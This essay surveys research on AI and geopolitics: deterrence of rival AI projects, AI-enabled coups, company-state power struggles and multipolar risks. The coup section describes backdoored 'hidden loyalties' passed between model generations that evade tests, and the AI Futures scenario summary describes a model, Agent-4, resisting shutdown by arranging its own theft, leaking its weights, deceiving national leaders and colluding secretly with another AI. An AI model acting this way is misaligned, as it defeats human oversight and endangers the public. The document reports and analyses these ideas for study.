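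MAIM requires that states can detect a dangerous project in time, that they can stop it, and that stopping it doesn't set off a larger war. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the first two conditions hold for now. Advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to see what they are doing. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja add that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

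The third condition would take deliberate effort. States would have to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, keep talking about where the limits lay, and accept inspections. They would also have to avoid fortifying their own data centres too heavily, since a rival might see that as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### Would the threat work?

The first objections were to the nuclear comparison. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and find none of them clearly present in MAIM. For instance, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, and its victim can see it coming, knows who launched it and can be fairly sure of hitting back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAD relies on threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on threatening to stop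 a project before it succeeds, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and its threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. This answers several of the objections but leaves two of the most important unresolved, whether a state could recognise the moment to act and whether acting would succeed.

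Rivals would find it hard to tell when a country had fully automated AI research, because companies already use AI for part of that work and there is no obvious threshold between partial and full automation. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a model built to be good at programming will also be good at AI research, whether or not anyone intended it. A country could reach full automation through many small steps, none of them worth a war. The essay also finds the plan circular, because a state would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but might not know when to make the threat without them.

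Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. It is also an easier case for deterrence, because a blackout is obvious to everyone, while the last human researcher could leave an AI project without any outward sign.

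Stopping the leader's project may be harder than detecting it. MIRI points out that engineers monitor training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if someone tampers with one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI hardware is spread across more sites and owners than those centrifuges were. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author also helped to write an earlier RAND critique of MAIM, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both projects but never halted either. The exercises were few, and their rules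 reflect the designers' guesses about what sabotage can do.

If sabotage only causes delay, a determined government might accept the delay and carry on. The earlier RAND critique went further, arguing that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue and hope for the best. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would still help because it could steer the rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection. They add that a rival that ignored every warning would have shown its intentions.

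How much a delay helps the trailing side depends on how far behind it is. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States. At that distance, six months of lost work would erase the lead even if the American programme survived. Theft could also close the gap, with less violence. A commenter defending MAIM under their article suggested counting the theft of a rival's model as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. But once automated research had begun in earnest, six months might bring as much progress as several ordinary years, so theft or sabotage would have to come much sooner to be useful.

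The most serious problem is the danger of escalation. As Wildeford and Delaney note, the first Trump administration declared in its 2018 nuclear policy review that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack on a data centre would be more provocative. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and if American leaders expected this, the threat of an attack would not restrain them. MIRI thinks that a state whose sabotage kept failing would be tempted to threaten broader punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Such threats tend to be less stable than the threat to make a particular project fail.

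Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the pursuit of superintelligence itself. They argue that frightened states would attack each other's projects with or without a doctrine, and that agreed steps would at least make the attacks less chaotic. This is a good answer to anyone who expects calm without MAIM, but a weaker defence of the advice to leave data centres exposed. Exposure reassures a rival that it could stop a bid for dominance later, but it also makes striking now easier and more rewarding. RAND's Frelinger and Mueller recommend almost the reverse, a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A country with good defences has less to fear from a rival's lead, and so less reason to attack.

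MIRI would keep the idea of deterrence but set the limits much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A government could monitor these far more easily than the autonomy of software, and would have years to respond. Limits this early would prevent or delay many of AI's benefits. States would also have to threaten force while the danger was still distant, when such threats are hardest to believe.

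### How likely an attack would be

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which pressure to strike first could lead to war, and concludes that the probability is low in absolute terms. It also finds that war is more likely to come from a leader trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from an attempt to prevent one. This fits the bargaining theory, since a state with a monopoly can expect to be weaker once its rivals catch up. It would also know what its technology could do, whereas a state that attacked earlier would be acting on a forecast. The United States did not go to war to preserve its nuclear monopoly, but the finding means that a lead might bring war even if no rival tried to stop the leader from gaining it.

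Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a state that was behind might not attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless from the outside. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

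Several of these reasons would disappear if governments took superintelligence seriously. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, describes a dilemma for government advisers. Leaders who understand how powerful AI could become are better placed to prepare for it, but they are also the ones who might think an attack worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that intelligence agencies in both countries already understand the stakes. But Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that some influential figures in China seem to doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence.

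Delaney has tried to quantify the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, which could range from cyberattacks and cut cables to missile strikes and nuclear explosions high above the country. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

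The same figures also imply a 42 per cent chance of serious Chinese sabotage and a 17 per cent chance that the United States would refuse to give way after it. These are one analyst's judgements. Delaney thinks the milder forms of sabotage much more likely than the violent ones, so the figures are not a forecast of war and are compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate. Two nuclear powers could spend years damaging each other's computers without either calling it a war, but in each round one might misjudge how far the other would go.

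A country too far behind to compete might be more likely to attack than the runner-up, which can hope to catch up or steal what it needs. Delaney suggests that Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason than China to turn to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country in this position might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. An agreement between the United States and China would not necessarily reassure Russia, since two superintelligent rivals could threaten it as much as one.

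### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, makes a large share of the world's most advanced chips. The United States and China might fight over the island even without AI, but Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Under its policy of strategic ambiguity, the United States does not say whether it would defend Taiwan. China has to allow for American military intervention and severe economic penalties.

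A state that wanted to slow down American AI would have reasons to target Taiwan's chip factories rather than American data centres. The factories are few, hard to replace and outside the United States. China could interrupt their exports with a blockade, without attacking the United States, so its leaders might hope to avoid nuclear retaliation. They could easily be wrong. Delaney points out that once American and Chinese forces were fighting near Taiwan, attacks on AI infrastructure inside the United States would also seem less outlandish.

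Cutting off the supply of new chips would do the most damage while AI companies were still expanding their data centres. It would do much less once an intelligence explosion had begun, because the chips already installed would keep running and better software could make them more productive. A government that saw attacking chip plants as its best way to stop a rival would therefore have to act early, when it had the least evidence that it needed to.

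American policy also affects how much China would lose if Taiwan's chip plants were destroyed. If export controls kept the best chips out of China, the loss would hurt the United States far more than it hurt China. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened those controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under some conditions. Taiwanese factories make that chip, so each sale gives China a little more reason to keep them working, but also helps it catch up.

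## The case that the main struggle would be inside states

A country could win the race for superintelligence and still lose its government to a small group of its own citizens. Theories of dominance and preventive war usually treat a country as a single actor, which leaves this possibility out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could illegitimately seize state power by relying on AI in place of human cooperation. They think such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. If it happened in the country with the most advanced AI, the new rulers might go on to dominate the rest of the world.

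### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and the attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. A third official carried out the order, but by then it had caused a scandal. Soldiers, too, have often refused to take part in coups.

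Obedient machines could remove this restraint. Davidson and colleagues have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. They acknowledge that this is far beyond what AI could do when they wrote. They roughly estimate that if AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of such systems by 2030. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000.

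### How a few people could control the machines

The simplest danger is that AI systems would openly obey one person. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, since they anticipate strong pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. But a president who commands the armed forces can reasonably ask that military robots obey presidential orders. The developers might then train the robots to obey both the president and the law, without settling what the robots should do when the two conflict. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires, and a robot could be easier than a soldier to deceive about what had just happened.

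An AI system could also appear to serve the government while secretly serving someone else, most likely the head of a leading AI company. Once AI systems had replaced the company's researchers, the chief executive could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. That generation would do the same to its successors, some of which would eventually design or control weapons for the army. The weapons would pass every test, and the hidden loyalty would take effect only when the chief executive gave an order.

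Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a particular moment, but the deception so far is basic and easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors looked for a model's hidden objective. Teams that could examine the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. This suggests that auditors can succeed if companies give them enough access, though it is weaker evidence that they could do so with a model that superhuman AI researchers had designed to fool them.

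Finally, a few people might gain exclusive access to the strongest systems. Training costs keep rising, which could reduce the number of leading developers, and automated research could then turn a small lead into a large one. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that the first four months after full automation would bring as much progress as three ordinary years. Executives at the leading company could cite security to restrict the best models, and would no longer employ human researchers who needed to use them. Exclusive access would make the other dangers worse. A president could ask a superhuman AI which military systems would obey an illegal order, and a chief executive could give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else had the skill to detect.

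### Presidents, officers and chief executives

A head of state starts with legal authority and can move slowly. Governments often lack the staff to use all their powers. Cheap AI labour would let a president enforce neglected laws against opponents, watch far more people, and replace officials who might object, including those who run elections. Elected leaders in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland have weakened the checks on their power without such help. Polish voters still removed their government in 2023, but removing a government this way depends on people who will count the votes honestly and leaders who have to accept the result.

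Officers attempting a coup have weapons but need the rest of the army to stand aside. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 soldiers were enough to overthrow the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small forces can win because everyone else believes the outcome is already decided. In one of the paper's scenarios, a few officers without robot soldiers hack the AI adviser that most of the military relies on, so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support.

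Company leaders have neither legal authority nor troops, so they would have to hide loyalties in systems the state had bought, hack its weapons, or build weapons of their own. Davidson and colleagues consider a secret private army less plausible than a large civilian industry that its owner could quickly convert to military use. In their example, a company with a near monopoly on AI fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of small drones to attack military and political leaders.

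The president's route looks the most dangerous of these because it depends on the fewest things going right. It could also begin with measures that many voters support, such as cutting the cost of government.

### What companies and governments hold over each other

Most struggles between a government and an AI company would stop well short of a coup. The companies have the models, most of the people who understand them and much of the computing power. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the US government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. He warns that a breakthrough inside a company could surprise the government. A company could also cut off a weaker state's access to its models during a dispute over tax or regulation.

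Dependence would add to this power. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how an AI supplier could exploit a business that had dismissed much of its staff and reorganised around AI. The supplier could raise prices until it took most of the profit, or quietly provide a worse service, which the business would struggle to prove. A ministry that had replaced its officials with AI would be in much the same position.

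Governments make the law and control the police and the army. They can arrest a company's executives and withhold the land, planning permission and vast amounts of electricity that its data centres need. A company that defied its own government would therefore probably lose, at least until it had machines that could defend it, and before then it would do better to make itself useful to the government.

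Carvalho expects the US government and AI companies to merge rather than fight. To stay ahead of China, the government would exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. It would also help finance them and protect their models from spies, and it would choose which companies got this support. The favoured companies could then borrow cheaply and buy up power stations, chip makers and much of the economy that depends on AI. Carvalho calls the result the "AI complex" and says an authoritarian government could make it even more dangerous by taking it over.

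He presents this as an extreme possibility, and it depends on advanced AI remaining expensive. If small organisations could run AGI on their own computers, no company could coerce anyone by refusing service. Carvalho thought this had become more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it had apparently trained at low cost.

### Contracts, nationalisation and regulatory capture

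The US government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic shows how a contract can become a struggle over control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned that the military could use the company's Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and he refused to back down. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other federal agencies may still buy it. In a separate case that summer, a California judge had found that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism.

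The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to block tasks the military considered necessary. This matters for the debate about coups because Davidson and colleagues want suppliers to write limits on government use into their contracts. They argue that a government can't change such terms on its own. But it can switch suppliers, and the threat of losing defence work gives every other company a reason to ask for fewer limits. The Pentagon's fear is also reasonable, because a company that can decide what an army's AI will refuse to do has a kind of power over the army that voters didn't give it.

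Ownership would give a government more direct control. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that in June President Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take a share. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In October, Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central control in the name of goals such as safety, security or jobs.

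These proposals would shift very different amounts of power. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions publicly held shares without votes, which would bring in money but no control, and "golden shares", which would let a government veto decisions that threatened public safety. Full nationalisation would let the government decide what the models do and who may use them. In practice, the president and a few officials might make those decisions, unless the legislature and the courts also had powers over the project.

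Companies can also gain power by helping to write the rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reprinted from the news site Axios, describes proposals that Amodei published on 30 November, including compulsory audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, and government authority to block training or releases. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. Outside evaluators would make hidden loyalties harder to create, but rules that drove out smaller developers would leave fewer people able to check the large ones. Congress had passed no new law by then, although the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September.

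### Could one company outgrow the world?

A company might not need to seize the state if it could become richer than everyone else. Davidson considers this in an appendix to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. That monopoly would give it control of nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, after adjusting for quality.

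Thinking alone produces few goods, so the company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it. Even a company that spent $1 trillion a year could not exceed that total through purchases alone, so it would have to own machines that built more machines. Davidson generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months left before a rival breaks its monopoly. If its capital doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion (2⁹ × $1 trillion), more than everyone else.

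The outcome depends heavily on that doubling time. Davidson estimates that it would be about a year just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months, and the company would need to keep its monopoly for almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else grew. He called the outcome plausible but unlikely. He later judged it somewhat more plausible, because the company might start expanding after an intelligence explosion, with AI that could design much faster-growing industries.

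A company has one advantage over a country, which is that it can decide as a single organisation to refuse sales that would help its competitors catch up. But it would have to keep the government from intervening the whole time, and a government would have obvious reasons to stop a company whose factories could produce an army. Antitrust law might not stop the company in time, since complex cases often take years and American law permits a monopoly that does not behave anti-competitively. The government could act faster by using emergency powers or sending soldiers to the factories. The company would have the best chance of avoiding this if the government depended too much on its services to risk a fight.

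### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want to prevent anyone from secretly gaining control of enough obedient machines to seize power. They would share the strongest AI advisers with the public where possible. Where that was too dangerous, the legislature (including opposition parties), auditors and many employees would get the same access as the president and the company's executives. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect vital systems. Few people would have access to AI for weapons research, but several branches of government would oversee it.

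The main rule for military AI is that no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. One way is to put each small group of autonomous weapons under a different junior officer, so that a general would still have to persuade human subordinates. Another is to require several officials to approve orders to a large force, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. The army would also buy from several suppliers that used different developers' AI, since a single developer could otherwise corrupt every system. More tentatively, the paper suggests forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens and fitting them with an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

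Training military robots to obey the law is hard because someone has to decide what the law means. If every robot deferred to the supreme court, the judges could stage a coup, whereas soldiers today would probably ignore a court that gave itself the powers of the president and the legislature. Davidson and colleagues have no complete answer, but they recommend testing the systems on a vast number of strange and disputed cases before anyone relies on them.

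Independent auditors would examine a model's inner workings, its training data and the code behind it for hidden loyalties. Different teams would control different stages of development, so no one person could alter the whole process. Companies would have to disclose how capable their models were, including those they used only internally, and who was using large amounts of computing power. Whistleblowers would have legal protection.

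A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might be able to remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that most people who seize power are probably opportunists who would never try unless an opportunity came to them. They also hope for broad agreement on safeguards while nobody knows who could take over. That hope is more convincing for company executives, who may well fear one another, than for a president who already expects to be the one who could.

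### Would existing checks hold?

Having several developers with similar systems would be a strong protection, because they could audit one another and supply the army separately. Some evidence suggests that development is becoming less concentrated. In a dataset that Davidson and colleagues cite, four groups had trained the most expensive models up to 2020, and more than twenty did so afterwards. Less wealthy groups can often match a leading model within a year or two, but even a year might be far too long during an intelligence explosion. Competition among companies also offers little protection against a president who can give orders to all of them.

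Federalism would hinder a gradual takeover. American states run elections and have their own police and courts, so a president with a perfectly loyal federal bureaucracy would still have to deal with fifty other governments. Federalism would be a weaker defence against a sudden armed coup in the capital, particularly as a president can take command of the states' National Guard troops. If the states bought their AI from the same supplier as Washington, any hidden loyalty in those systems would affect the states too.

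Courts can rule against the executive, as the Californian case shows, but that ruling came months after the Pentagon had acted, and courts rely on officials to carry out their decisions. Military procurement is slow and cautious, so human soldiers would remain in place for some time after suitable robots existed. This delay gives less protection than it seems to, since the coups in Dahomey and Ghana needed only a tiny part of the army. Hidden loyalties could also enter a company's internal systems years before the army began its tests.

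All of these checks are weakest in an emergency. A government that feared attack, or believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead, might put autonomous weapons into service before settling whose orders they should follow. Pandemics and natural disasters can also give leaders emergency powers with little oversight. The international dangers would then increase the domestic one, and a leader who wanted more power would have a reason to exaggerate the foreign threat.

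Davidson and colleagues call the risk of a coup "alarmingly high" but do not estimate its probability or say how many leaders would want to seize power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, so the motive is common enough, but very few happened in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues give good reasons to think that AI could weaken what has protected those democracies, but they do not show that the protection would fail before governments noticed the problem.

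### The prize that centralisation would create

Some people fear a chaotic race and so propose putting all of a country's advanced AI work into one government project. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the American government does something close to this. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could spend more on safety, guard its models better against theft and face less pressure to rush.

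A centralised AI project would also be a very attractive target for anyone planning a coup. Whoever controlled it would control the country's only leading models, and the army would have no other supplier. No outside expert would know enough to check those models for hidden loyalties, and the project's own audits might rely on AI systems that were themselves disloyal. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against centralisation unless other dangers make it necessary. In that case, they prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, with several firms licensed to sell access to the project's models. The legislature could approve the project's leaders, and allied governments could help oversee it, much as Britain and Canada had seats on a joint committee that managed the development of the atomic bomb.

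These arrangements would take time to negotiate and would slow the project's decisions. A government that centralised AI because it feared losing a race would be tempted to do without them.

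## The case that power would spread to many competing actors

A government might fail to keep advanced AI to itself. Spies could steal the leading models, companies could publish theirs, or somebody could find a much cheaper way to build them. If the technology reached rivals quickly, many states, companies and private groups might have superintelligent help at about the same time. Researchers call this a multipolar outcome, meaning that several actors hold the power to shape what follows. Pessimists expect that no authority would be strong enough to enforce rules and that every actor would fear being overtaken by another.

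The number of actors matters because each pair can face the kind of commitment problem that leads to preventive war. Two rivals make one pair, ten make 45, and twenty make 190. Instability could also come from weapons in too many hands, a rush for resources that nobody owns, commercial competition, or the AI systems themselves.

### RAND's eight scenarios

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight possible futures, sorted by how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it.

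| Who gains power | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the Wild Frontier scenario, AGI spreads to many competing actors because export controls on advanced chips fail, powerful models leak or their owners publish them, and AGI turns out to be cheap to build. Corporations rush to automate their work, criminals launch sophisticated cyberattacks, and hostile states grow more aggressive. The United States may have to deal with all of this at once. Careful developers try to keep their systems under control, but reckless ones build superintelligence too, and people use AI for tasks so complicated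 that nobody can check the results. Governments lose power because they are overstretched, even though no rival has defeated them.

Other decentralised scenarios turn out very differently. In the scenario led by democracies, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the United States and its allies restrict the supply of chips and stay ahead. In Cold War 2, which also counts as decentralised, only the United States and China matter because AGI remains too expensive for anyone else. The cost of building AGI therefore seems to matter more than how many actors start the race, and if it stays high, power may spread to only two governments and a few companies.

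Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 26 specialists, then chose their scenarios for impact rather than probability, so the table doesn't indicate how likely a free-for-all is. They also point out that most of the interviewees were AI experts, who may have focused too much on the technology.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also sorts its scenarios by how concentrated AI development is, but its other measure is the speed of progress. In its "Plateau" scenario, progress stalls by 2026 and small, cheap models that run on local machines matter most. Progress did not stall that early, but a later stall could still let AI spread widely, because the leaders would have stopped pulling ahead. The AI that spread would then be much weaker than superintelligence.

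### Dangerous technologies in many hands

The danger of a technology spreading depends largely on its offence-defence balance, meaning whether it helps attackers or defenders more. AI that finds flaws in software could help either side. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to find the flaws, write the fixes and persuade every hospital and power company to install them. But a software company can search its own code before it sells a product, and a single fix can protect millions of customers. Defence looks harder in biology, because an engineered pathogen could spread by itself, while a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured before it reaches billions of people.

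A small risk from each actor can add up to a large one. Suppose each actor with a certain technology has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, on purpose or by accident. With n such actors and independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 1 per cent with 10 actors, 10 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 1,000. The risk also grows over time, so with 100 actors the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is about 63 per cent.

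The risk would differ between actors. Governments and large companies would probably get the technology first, and they have a lot to lose. Deterrence also works on them, because a victim knows where to retaliate. If terrorists or careless amateurs got it later, the average risk per actor would rise as the number of actors grew.

If better defences stopped 99 out of every 100 attempts, the yearly risk from 1,000 actors would fall from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. But each time the number of actors grew tenfold, the share of attempts that got through would have to fall to a tenth of its previous level to keep the total risk steady. In RAND's New '90s scenario, the US government decides that defenders can't keep up, because AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, and takes direct control of AI development to prevent the technology from spreading.

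Attacks with existing weapons can multiply quickly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. A drone attack is far from a catastrophe, however, and they say that what has spread from war zones so far is human skill rather than knowledge of AI. They think AI will probably help terrorists attempt more attacks and succeed more often. They are less confident that the attacks would kill more people, because good planning doesn't remove the practical difficulty of making and using a weapon. That difficulty protects people today, but would protect them much less if AI could guide someone through every step or control the laboratory equipment itself.

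### The race for unclaimed resources

Actors might also race to claim the energy and materials in space, which nobody yet owns. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson argues that the result depends on whether a modest lead would be enough to claim nearly everything. A country that produces 60 per cent of the world's output would keep the same relative power if it could claim only 60 per cent of the solar system's resources, but would become dominant if it could claim more than 90 per cent. Davidson finds the second outcome plausible but does not try to settle the question.

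Machines that build copies of themselves could make a small lead decisive. If two countries send identical machines into space a year apart, and the machines double in number every three months, the first country will have 16 times as many when the second country's machines arrive. If both then grow at the same rate until they run out of resources, the first country ends up with 94 per cent of the resources. If the machines take a year to double, it gets only two-thirds. As in an AI takeoff, a head start matters more when growth is faster. The example assumes that the second country leaves the first one's machines alone, but it might try to seize or destroy them.

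Even dividing the solar system in proportion to economic output could make a temporary advantage permanent. Davidson imagines a country that produces 90 per cent of the world's output because it has far better technology. Its rivals would normally catch up once it had nothing left to invent. But if it claimed 90 per cent of the solar system before they did, it would stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology.

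Even an actor that would be content with its present share therefore has a reason to hurry, because it can't be sure that the others will wait. The same fear can arise wherever valuable assets have no settled owner, as in Russia after the Soviet collapse. The Outer Space Treaty forbids governments from claiming territory in space, but no international body could force a superintelligent power to obey it.

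Other countries might see the danger and resist. Davidson notes that they would be especially likely to resist if they thought the leader would become strong enough to dominate them completely, though the leader might find a convincing way to promise to respect their sovereignty. The leader's launch sites would be on Earth, within reach of its rivals' missiles. A large industry in space would also take time to build, even with superintelligent help, so governments might have longer to negotiate over space than over cyberweapons or pathogens. An agreement on fixed shares of space would remove most of the reason to rush if everyone believed the others would keep to it.

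### Competition that nobody can afford to leave

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) that competition could be disastrous even if nobody wanted to attack or dominate anyone. He tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, organisation or machine is the cause. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that continues in much the same way whoever carries out its parts. Critch's most obvious examples are wars and economies. For instance, if one company drops out of a price war, its competitors take its customers and the price war goes on.

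In one of Andrew Critch's stories, companies automate their management and then nearly everything else. These companies trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from the rest of the economy. Each company automates because its competitors are doing so. Nobody decides that the economy should stop serving people, and a company that pulled out would lose its business to the others.

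Fully automated companies could take over an economy even if very few companies chose full automation at first. Suppose that they start with 1 per cent of output. If they grow by 4 per cent a year and all other companies grow by 2 per cent, they need more than two centuries to reach half of the economy. But if AI speeds up growth so that automated companies double in size every year and the others grow by 50 per cent, they reach half in 16 years.

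It is not obvious why this would hurt anyone. If each company's AI faithfully served its shareholders, it could trade in the network, work as efficiently as its competitors and still pay out its profits. The most likely victims would be people who owned no shares, or who suffered from pollution and other harms that the companies did not have to pay for. Governments usually handle such problems with taxes and laws that apply to every competitor at once. This scenario therefore depends on governments being too weak, too slow or too dependent on the companies to act. That is easier to imagine between countries than within one, because a government that restrained its own companies might only help foreign competitors.

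### AI systems as competitors

The competitors might include AI systems with aims of their own. The AI Futures scenario follows such a contest through 2027. AI Futures does not consider that year the most representative forecast and thinks much the same could happen in 2030 or 2035. In the scenario, the leading American company has a model called Agent-4, whose goals conflict with those of its makers. Agent-4 expects them to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The copy then makes a secret pact with China's leading AI, which also has hidden goals.

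After Washington orders the shutdown, Agent-4 leaks its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computing power can run it. It tells the leaders of several dozen countries that the United States got rid of it because it refused to serve American dominance. Washington offers other countries 15 per cent of its AI computing power if they allow inspections. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin to use Agent-4. Some put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles.

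Iranian drones then hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. The two rogue systems, China's AI and Agent-4, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. The United States has its own model, Elara-3, which does what its makers want. The rogue systems expect to fall behind it because the United States has more computing power to improve it. They therefore offer Elara-3 a deal while they can still do serious damage. China's AI will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

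The weaker side gets three-quarters because Elara-3, like the people it represents, would rather accept a small share than risk a terrible war. But neither side trusts the other to keep the deal after growing stronger. The three systems solve this commitment problem by designing a new AI that will enforce the terms and run on most of the world's AI chips. Until enough suitable chips exist, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The public hears only about an arms control treaty.

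The scenario's main author thinks rogue systems would have some advantages over trustworthy ones. They could exploit whichever field most favoured attackers, and they could break the law without asking permission. A trustworthy system, though, would have human support and would not have to maintain a lie.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenario, writes that its events feel "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises, but those exercises depend on the participants' ideas about AI. The main author says the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and that he chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. The scenario is more useful as an account of bargaining than as a forecast. It suggests that AI systems might fight or make deals for the same reasons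 as states, if they had lasting goals and could act on them secretly.

### Regional wars and middle powers

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers, but AI could also change the many smaller wars. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. They examine how such conflicts might draw in the great powers. For the most direct route, they express the risk as the rate of smaller conflicts multiplied by the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share of escalations that nobody manages to contain.

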